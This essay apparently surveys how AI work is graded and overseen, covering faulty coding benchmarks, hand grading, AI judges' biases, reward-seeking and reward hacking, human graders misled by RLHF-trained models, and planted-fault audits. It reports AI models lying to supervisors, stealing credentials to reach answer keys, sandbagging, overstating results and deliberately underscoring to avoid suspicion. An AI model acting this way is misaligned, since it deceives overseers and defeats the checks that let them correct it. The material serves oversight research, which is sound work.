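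These 138 tasks are not typical, because OpenAI picked ones that a strong model often failed. But they make up over a quarter of the benchmark, so about 16% of the whole would be faulty even if all the other tasks were sound. OpenAI's engineers looked for tasks that a correct solution could fail, while METR's maintainers judged whether particular rejected solutions were correct. These judgments can differ because an unfair test can also reject work that is wrong.

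Models sometimes pass unfair tests because the answer was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, but the model's reasoning included information about the option from the project's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so those tasks must have been in its training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

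OpenAI once recommended the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro but later withdrew the recommendation. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 tasks to be broken. In the other, human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared, so the real total may be higher.

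The two reviews differed most over lenient tests, which check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. This may be because an overly strict test produces failures that an agent can investigate, while a lenient one produces passes, which look like success. To find a lenient test, someone has to think of what it should have checked. Models have scored as high as 80.3% on the benchmark, but only about 70% of its tasks are sound, so some of those passes must be on broken tasks.

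### Hand grading at Epoch AI

Most professional work has no automatic tests. The research group Epoch AI has graded models by hand on tasks from its own work, using the criteria it would apply to an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round from October 2026, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had roughly the background information a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

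The two best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria. They did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that required judgment.

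*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but when their work was graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task.

The people who normally do this work therefore saw a difference between the two models that the index did not show. But this evidence is less direct than METR's because the index and the hand grading cover different tasks, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of the work that passes a test is bad. The October round also had so few tasks that a gap of 17 points could come from a handful of them. The scores do not show how much of Epoch's work AI can do either, since Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task after Fable 5.1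 began to succeed at it most of the time.

### AI judges' preference for their own work

Reviewing work by hand is slow, so a developer might want to use an AI judge instead. But Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Such a preference is a bias only if the model's work isn't better, so a test for bias needs a separate measure of quality, which Epoch's own standards provided here.

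Newer models may not be fairer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce the preference and sometimes increased it.

One likely cause is that a model grades work by the same standards it uses to produce it. In Epoch's October round, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but drew a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. A judge that rates crowded charts as thorough would prefer the model's chart. If such a judge had replaced the maintainers in METR's study, the gap might have shrunk without any improvement in the code.

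### Which rejected cases matter for safety

These studies measure quality, not misbehaviour. An agent that forgets the documentation has done a poor job, but it has not deceived anyone or exceeded its permissions, so the 24-point gap is not an estimate of how often tests miss misbehaviour. Most of the complaints about style and formatting have little to do with safety, except that code that is hard to read is also harder for people to check.

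Changes that passed the tests without fixing the problem are more worrying, especially if the agent told its user that the problem was solved. The agent may have made an honest mistake or tried only to pass the tests, and the code alone often won't show which. Changes that broke other parts of a project matter too. A maintainer can stop such a change before it does harm, but an agent with access to a running system may do damage before anyone reviews its work.

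Epoch's staff found that GPT-6 Astra, in an experiment on other models, had set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. As Hong and colleagues describe, Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do. The same mistake in a test for dangerous abilities would make a model look safer than it is.

Agents can also overstate their achievements. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, and Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". A reviewer can catch this by comparing the agent's report with its results, but a program that records only the final score would not detect a false report.

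Reviewers can also miss misbehaviour if they see only the finished work. In METR's pilot, several agents found the human developers' solution online. Staff discovered this by checking the runs, and excluded the affected ones from the results. A maintainer who saw only the code would probably have thought it unusually good, since it could closely resemble a change the project had already accepted.

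## What happens when the graded party adapts to the grader

The AI agents in METR's study had not been trained on the maintainers' verdicts, so those verdicts were a fresh check on their work. When a grader is used in training, however, its scores shape the model's next attempts, so over time the grader has to judge work that the model produces because similar work scored well. A grader that is right about most ordinary work can then do badly, even if nobody is trying to fool it.

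### Why the top score overstates quality

Suppose that a grader's score for each attempt is the attempt's true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

Suppose a grader's score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This grader is fairly good, since its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality, well above anything in Goldberg's study of psychiatric profiles.

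A developer now keeps the highest-scoring of 100 attempts. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The score's standard deviation is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41, so the winner's expected score is about 3.5. Quality and error have the same spread and count equally towards the score, so on average each contributes half of it. The winner's expected quality is therefore only about 1.8, which is still much better than the expected quality of a random attempt, 0.

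Under these assumptions, choosing from more attempts always gives better work. That changes if very large errors are common enough to turn up among the attempts. Suppose one attempt in 100 is a cheat that scores 10 regardless of its quality.

| Attempts to choose from | Winner's score, no cheats | Winner's quality, no cheats | Chance that a cheat wins | Winner's quality, with cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
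| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 63% | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | nearly 100% | 0.0 |

When some attempts cheat, a developer who chooses from 1,000 attempts ends up with worse work than one who chooses from 10. Checking the grader beforehand might not have revealed the problem, because a random sample of 50 attempts has a 60% chance of containing no cheats, and the grader is as accurate as before on attempts that don't cheat.

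Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times. In a simplified version, each round copies attempts in proportion to their scores, and cheats score twice as high as honest work. The odds of cheating then double every round, so cheats that start at 1% of attempts outnumber honest work after seven rounds. Biologists describe such changes with the Price equation, in which selection alone changes a trait's average by the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. In the first round here, that covariance is just under 0.01, so cheating rises from 1% to about 2% of attempts.

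*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to AI training. In its toy model, the reward depended only on an action's hidden quality, yet a separate trait that correlated with quality also became more common. A trait that correlated negatively with quality became rarer, and a trait absent from every action could not spread. Grading can therefore strengthen habits that it was never designed to assess.

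This argument applies to human graders as well as programs. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models selection using only how often each action earns a reward in each situation, and leaves out who evaluates the action and by what criteria. If an expert's verdicts feed into training, the expert's mistakes have the same effect as a program's.

A grader's good record also offers little protection against a shortcut that did not exist during testing. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), an automatic search chose a reward built from innate drives to train simulated agents. The experimenters then added a free action that reset the agents' needs. Learning collapsed, and the agents did worse than those trained on the task alone.

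### Essays written for a machine

Computer programs have marked essays since 1966, when Ellis Page introduced Project Essay Grade. The program measured surface features, such as essay length and word length, and weighted them to reproduce marks that people had given, much as Goldberg's formulas imitated psychologists. Page showed that the program's marks were hard to tell from a human rater's, even though it did not understand the essays.

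Advocates of later programs also relied on agreement with human marks. Perelman argues in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* that this agreement was not enough. When students write for a teacher, a longer essay may well be a better one. Once they know that a program rewards length, they can write longer essays without adding any thought.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, invited writing experts to trick its essay-scoring program, e-rater. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) told the writers how e-rater worked and asked them for essays that it would mark too high or too low. They measured its errors by comparing its marks with those of two trained readers. The writers found it easier to get undeserved high marks than undeserved low ones. One repeated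 the same few paragraphs many times and got e-rater's top mark, while the human readers marked the essay far lower.

The study shows that e-rater had weaknesses that the readers did not share. It does not show that people are harder to fool in general, because the writers were trying to fool the program, had detailed information about it, and were not asked to mislead the readers.

*Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that ETS responded by adding flags for such essays to later versions of e-rater, but other weaknesses remained. In 2014 Perelman, who had taught writing at MIT, and a group of students built a program that turned up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of long words. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks. A person would have noticed the problem within a few sentences, but Perelman had also found fault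 with human marking. In 2005 he had looked at sample essays from the SAT, another American admissions test, marked by people who had to work quickly, and found that length predicted most of the marks.

Ofqual, which regulates school and vocational qualifications in England, does not allow AI to be the only marker of a student's work. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, from the awarding body Gateway Qualifications, explains that Ofqual's rules define an assessor as a person. Ofqual has also raised concerns about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Its ban therefore does not rest on evidence that human markers are harder for students to game.

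*Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson's 2026 working paper for Ofqual, lists gaming among the risks regulators should monitor. It also says that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that AI marks are valid. The designers of an older program could choose which features of an essay it used, and an expert could trace how it reached a mark. With a language model, someone has to investigate whether the mark depends on anything relevant. Ofqual is more supportive of using AI to check human marking. A student who fooled the AI would gain less in that case, because a person would still give the mark.

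### Models that follow what they think the grader wants

Students who know their work will be marked can write for the marker. AI models can also reason about their graders, and researchers call it reward-seeking when a model acts on that reasoning. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking with two examples. An AI-controlled boat that spun in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that decides not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as its developers wanted.

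A model may behave well only as long as it expects someone to check, and an overseer cannot tell from the finished work whether this is so. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about their grader and observed whether the models' behaviour changed too (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

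The researchers generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader favoured one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership favoured the opposite. In the other set, they swapped the two preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same tasks. The direction of any difference in their behaviour showed whether the model followed the grader or the leadership.

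The training documents needed to set the grader's preferences against someone else's. In earlier trials, they described only one authority's wishes, and models guessed that other authorities would agree. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, and inferred that the leadership wanted it too. The researchers put the preferences in training documents rather than the prompt because a capable model might recognise an instruction in the prompt as a test.

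Researchers applied the method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, without the usual safety training. The first tests concerned matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over the run, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws. When the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, its behaviour changed much less between stages.

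A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

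In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's, so the late model mostly lied when it had learned that the leadership wanted honesty and the grader did not. Someone who saw only the 9% figure would have thought the model fairly trustworthy. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but it failed on three of four sets of tasks for a model trained to please users. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by the nonprofit Redwood Research. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

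The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks. The released version of o3 may behave differently because it had safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean only that the documents did not suit it.

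In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic deliberately produced a more extreme case by training a large model on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulations based on real incidents, the model stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no misconduct would have earned a high score.

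The researchers had selected the vulnerable environments, so this result does not estimate what ordinary training does. It does show that a developer could run many ordinary tests of a model's behaviour and miss the problem. Reading the model's reasoning helped in this case because a wish to satisfy the grader was stated openly there, but it may not always help. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of attention to a grader when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

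### Why more varied training may not help

Training a model on more kinds of task helps if it has learned a shortcut specific to one task, because the shortcut stops working on the others. But it may strengthen reward-seeking, because working out what the grader checks helps on every task.

Suppose training consists of 10,000 graded attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, a trick for that task can earn a reward in all 10,000. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick can earn a reward in only 100 attempts, but the habit of working out what the grader checks can still earn one in all 10,000.

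In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues gave this kind of argument a mathematical framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework splits the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers' tests of the framework's accounting in several training set-ups support its description of how traits spread, but do not show that variety has made a leading model more reward-seeking.

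An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. Even if reward-seeking is very rare before training, it comes to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed. The model assumes that reward-seeking works across tasks. Reward-seeking would lose that advantage if graders were so accurate that working out what they check was no more useful than doing the task properly, but that is hard to arrange across thousands of tasks.

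### People as the target

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to human judgment when a model trains on an imitation of it. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

For the reading task, the model was trained against reward models built from human judgments. There were too few human judgments to do the same for programming, so the reward there imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly written two or three simple tests, so a program earned its reward if it passed the two simplest tests available. This fixed check correlated at 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

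Evaluators then judged work from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
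| Evaluators' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The model's accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators approved 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%. Their error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers.

Wen and colleagues used a standard training method and did not set out to produce a misleading model. After training, however, the model supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

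This is strong evidence that hurried people can become worse graders of a model trained on their approval, but weaker evidence about expert reviewers. The 35 readers had experience with reading and question-answering, and the 10 programmers were students. METR's maintainers knew their projects well and could have noticed things that a student with ten minutes would miss. The models were also tiny compared with current ones, which make fewer mistakes on such tasks but might produce more convincing arguments for them.

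The problem has since appeared in a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) summarises similar findings for AI judges, where models trained against the judges learned to cheat too subtly for them to catch.

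A model may also take later reviewers into account. Højmark and colleagues describe an episode from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR's search for anomalously high scores would be less likely to find such a run.

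### Remedies

One remedy is to hide the grading criteria. Secrecy should help against people who take an exam once or twice, and the writers who tried to trick e-rater would have had a harder task without a description of the program. It helps less in training, because a model can learn what scores well from thousands of results without seeing the criteria. Some models also look for the criteria. In tests of reward-seeking, early and late versions of o3 searched for the grader or read it in up to a third of attempts. Hiding the criteria also prevents outsiders from inspecting them.

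Another possibility is to use several graders or change them regularly. If four graders make independent errors of the same size as before, luck affects their average score much less. The best of 100 attempts then has an expected quality of 2.2 instead of 1.8, and error adds only about 0.6 to its score. But averaging does not remove mistakes that AI judges share. Replacing a grader can defeat tricks that worked on the old one, but frequent changes could also favour a model that works out which grader it faces, for the reason given in the argument about varied training.

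Developers can also add a monitor to training and lower the score of any attempt that it flags. Hu and colleagues warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor does not detect, so a monitor that works well early in training may fail later. They instead let the model learn from flagged attempts, but only in a separate set of parameters that they delete after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed. They have tried this method only with small models and simple monitors.

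A simpler precaution is to keep some graders out of training. In the example with 100 attempts and no cheats, a second grader with independent errors would give the winner an average score of 1.8, its true quality. The drop from 3.5 would show the developer how far the first grader had overrated it. If both graders have the same weakness, there may be no drop, though tests with planted faults can reveal some of these weaknesses.

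The second grader loses some of its independence whenever a developer acts on its scores. A company that trains five models and releases the one the second grader rates highest is again selecting partly for error. With the same spreads as before, the winner would have an expected score of 1.6, half of it error. Choosing among five models creates much weaker pressure than thousands of rounds of training, but the pressure grows if the company keeps retraining until a model gets a high enough score from the second grader.

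Keeping a grader out of training also does not solve the problem of a model that behaves well whenever it expects any grader. To address that problem, a developer needs evidence from situations where the model does not expect a check, or experiments that change what it believes about the grader, like those of Højmark and colleagues.

Expert reviewers are a good choice for the grader kept out of training, since they read too slowly to score every training attempt. They become less suitable if the company trains a reward model on their past verdicts, because the next model will then have been trained to satisfy an imitation of their judgment.

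## Tests in which the fault is planted in advance

Expert reviewers miss some faults, but nobody can tell how many they miss in ordinary work, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in it. A tester can solve this by planting a fault in a piece of work, giving the work to a reviewer who does not know where the fault is, and recording whether the reviewer finds it. If a reviewer finds 35 of 50 planted faults, the hit rate is 70%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. The reviewer must also read some work without faults, because someone who flagged everything would find all 50.

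### What trained eyes overlook

In 2013, the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. In the last set, they had inserted a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Only four of the radiologists and none of the novices noticed it, as *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* recounts. An eye tracker showed that most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

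This result casts doubt on Blackett's argument that someone who can recognise every known event will notice an unknown one. The radiologists knew well what a lung looks like, but they were searching for one kind of thing. Similarly, a reviewer who is checking whether an agent edited the tests might scroll past the step where it copied a password. Blackett's argument may still hold for a reader with enough time and no particular target.

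Tests with a medically important surprise are more informative than tests with a gorilla, because missing a gorilla harms no patient. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five studies of inattentional blindness in radiology, and some of the unexpected objects were clinically relevant, such as a large breast mass. The review also notes that noticing one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice others. Someone who finds one cheat in a transcript therefore has reason to read the rest carefully.

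Experience can help or hinder people in noticing something unexpected. In the original version of the experiment, people counted a basketball team's passes in a film while someone dressed as a gorilla walked through the scene. Skilled players were more likely than novices to notice the gorilla. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that when a large gorilla was hidden in a fingerprint, professional analysts missed it more often than novices did. The paper interprets this as a sign of skill, since the analysts had learned to ignore whatever does not help them compare two prints. The same habit would make it harder to find misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

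### Faults that seldom appear

Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Their participants looked for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

Other psychologists suspected that people were seeing the rare targets but pressing the "no" button out of habit. Participants who could correct their last answer did catch many of their mistakes. But reading a long transcript is a difficult search, and *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that later experiments found only a marginal benefit from allowing corrections when the search was difficult.

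Doctors show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had breast-screening experts read the same cancers under two conditions. The experts missed 30% of them in clinical conditions, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancers were common. Because the scans were equally hard in both conditions, the difference came from how often the experts saw a cancer.

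An airport screening game included much rarer targets. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these 30 only 27% of the time.

| Search | Missed when targets were more common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
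| Tools among other objects | 7% (in half of displays) | 30% (in 1% of displays) |
| Breast cancers, read by experts | 12% | 30% |
| Illegal items in the screening game | 8% (items appearing more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing less than 0.15% of the time) |

Unlike the other two searches, the game compared kinds of item within the same stream of bags, so players who regularly found illegal items still overlooked the unusual ones. In AI oversight, reviewers who catch agents copying solutions every week may likewise get no better at noticing a kind of misbehaviour that comes up once a year.

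In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. An AI judge that reads each transcript in a separate session has not just read hundreds of clean ones, so it has no comparable reason to expect the next one to be clean. That is an argument for having the AI judge read transcripts first, even if a fresh and attentive expert would do better on any single transcript.

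### How planting faults changes the reviewers

Many countries require airports to test screeners routinely with planted threats. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and tells the screener at once if they have spotted it. Screeners whose monthly score falls too low have to take more training. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

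In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with known answers and told students afterwards where the T had been, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very rare.

The second experiment had two targets, a T and an O, and the researchers planted one more often than the other. The students improved mainly on that letter. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people did not inspect more items but looked toward those that resembled the planted target, which may explain the improvement. A fourth experiment suggested that people improved because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback alone.

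A company that plants faults in transcripts should expect this to affect its reviewers in two ways. Suppose it adds 50 altered transcripts to 10,000 ordinary ones, ten of which contain real misbehaviour. Reviewers then meet bad cases about six times as often as before, so they may read more alertly and catch a larger share of them than they would without the planted cases. This is a benefit if the company keeps planting faults, but a single test would then overstate how well the reviewers normally do. Reviewers may also start looking for the kinds of fault the company planted and become less likely to notice others.

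Methods other than planting can also reduce misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets into simulated breast screening was no better than having two people read each scan. Double reading costs twice as much, however, and Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on it as mixed.

Most of these experiments used images, whereas transcripts are text. *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) adapted the design by having physicians interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. A company could test its transcript readers the same way, by inserting one strange action into an otherwise ordinary run.

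### Reviewers who see the fault but weigh it differently

A grader has to notice a fault and then decide how much it matters. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) used planted mistakes to study the second step. Participants looked at scenes near railway tracks in which an AI had supposedly highlighted every person it detected, though Müller had made the highlights by hand. The original picture appeared beside the highlighted one, so the mistakes were fairly easy to see.

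In the first experiment, 33 people rated how well the AI had done its job in 48 sequences of ten images, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95 when the AI found everyone, 66 when it missed people who were hard to see, and 54 when it missed people in plain sight.

The position of the missed person mattered even more. When the missed person was hard to see, the average fell to 36 if they were on the tracks right in front of the train, but was 82 if they were far away and off the tracks. Yet participants had watched a video explaining that the AI could not assess danger and that its only task was to detect people. A fixed count of missed people would not have reflected where they stood.

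Whether the participants were wrong depends on what the rating is for. Someone choosing between two detectors needs to know how often each one misses people, and a rating that depends on where those people stood is a poor guide to that. But a missed person on the tracks matters a great deal when deciding whether the train may run. A developer could ask reviewers for the two judgments separately.

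The ratings also depended on whether participants judged single images or the whole sequence. For people missed in plain sight, the average was 69 when participants rated each image and 54 when they rated the whole sequence. Reviewers who score an agent's run step by step might therefore judge it more mildly than reviewers who score the whole run. The participants came from a university's volunteer pool, and professional safety auditors might weigh mistakes differently.

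### A model with a hidden objective

Testers can also plant a fault in a model itself and then ask people to find out what is wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it.

The researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents that described 52 invented biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to avoid revealing its objective when questioned. Afterwards the model also exploited biases that had appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

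Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them could examine its weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to bring out odd behaviour, and examined the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into features that people can often interpret. In a later study that was not blind, the researchers also found that the model, which hid its objective when it wrote as an assistant, revealed more about it when they had it write the user's part of the conversation.

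The game is good evidence that skilled people with full access can find a hidden objective. It is weaker evidence that access made the difference, because only one team lacked it and that team may have differed in other ways. The training data also contained documents that described the biases outright, which would not be there if a model had picked up a bad aim by accident during reinforcement learning. The teams were also studying one model they already suspected, whereas an auditor who had examined 99 sound models might look less hard at the hundredth.

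### Automated auditors

Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave similar work to AI agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. One agent played the auditing game, another wrote tests for a behaviour the researchers had described, and a third held many conversations with a model to look for anything strange.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the hidden objective in one investigation | 13% of attempts |
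| Find it by pooling many investigations | 42% of attempts |
| Write a test that separates a model with a known quirk from a normal one | 88% of attempts |
| Discover unknown quirks through conversation | 7 of 10 quirks |

The investigating agent often settled on an early idea and followed it too far, which is why pooling separate investigations helped. Its results are not directly comparable with those of the human teams, who had more time. The agents did much better when somebody told them what to look for.

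*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to users. The models did not admit to the behaviour when asked. An investigating agent did best when it could use other models to write varied prompts for the model under study. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not help the agent, so testing a tool separately is not enough to show that it will improve an audit.

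The AuditBench researchers also found that models were easier to audit when they had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents rather than from demonstrations. The 2025 auditing game relied heavily on such documents, so it may have been easier than auditing a model that had learned a bad behaviour without them.

An auditor's task is harder when the planted fault is a failure to do something. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a game to test ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. One team trained some models to underperform, and a second team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. A sandbagging model that imitated a weaker one well looked much like a model that really was weak.

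Training the suspect models on a single correct demonstration brought out their full ability. It sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

### Inserted bugs

Software is convenient for planting faults because a tester can change a line and confirm that the program now fails. In an early example, OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 on these examples to criticise code.

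The critic found more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. For naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But the critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. The model is long obsolete, so these results are weak evidence of what AI reviewers can do today. They do show how a person can help by removing false alarms, even when the model finds more bugs.

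A 2026 successor, *ASMR-Bench*, used faults that were harder to find. Eric Gan and colleagues made sabotaged versions of the code from nine machine-learning research projects. Each version still appeared to follow the method in the published paper, but a change to the data, the settings or the scoring code led to a different conclusion. AI models, and people assisted by models, then looked for the sabotage.

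Neither did so reliably. The best auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its first suggested repair was right in 42% of cases. Newer models may do better, but they may also be better at sabotage.

The harder task probably explains much of the contrast with the 2024 study. An ordinary bug makes a program do something obviously wrong. The sabotaged projects ran normally and produced believable results, so an auditor had to know enough about the research to see that a setting was unreasonable. Tests that plant only ordinary bugs would make AI and human reviewers look better at catching deliberate sabotage than they are.

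### Faults that nobody thought to plant

If a tester has never imagined that an agent might read the answer from a scoring program's memory, the test will not include that cheat, and a monitor could score 100% without being able to recognise it. Planting more faults of the same kinds reduces uncertainty only about how well the monitor detects those kinds.

Testers can reduce the problem by having one group invent the faults and another look for them, as in the auditing games. The first group can then try to defeat the methods it expects the second to use. AI models can also suggest faults, although in *ASMR-Bench* their sabotage was easier to detect than people's.

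Another option is to collect real cases. In July 2026 AISI tested a cheating monitor on examples that its staff had found by hand, and used the results to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. The examples included only cheating that somebody had found, so AISI treats the monitor's count as a minimum. Planted faults can include some that are harder to find than any the staff have discovered.

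### Models that suspect a test

Many tests of AI systems plant a temptation instead of a fault. For example, the tester leaves an answer key where the agent can get it and watches whether the agent takes it. This measures the agent's conduct rather than the grader's hit rate, and it works only if the agent behaves as it would outside the test. An agent that suspects a trap can leave the answer key alone, whereas suspicion does not remove an inserted bug.

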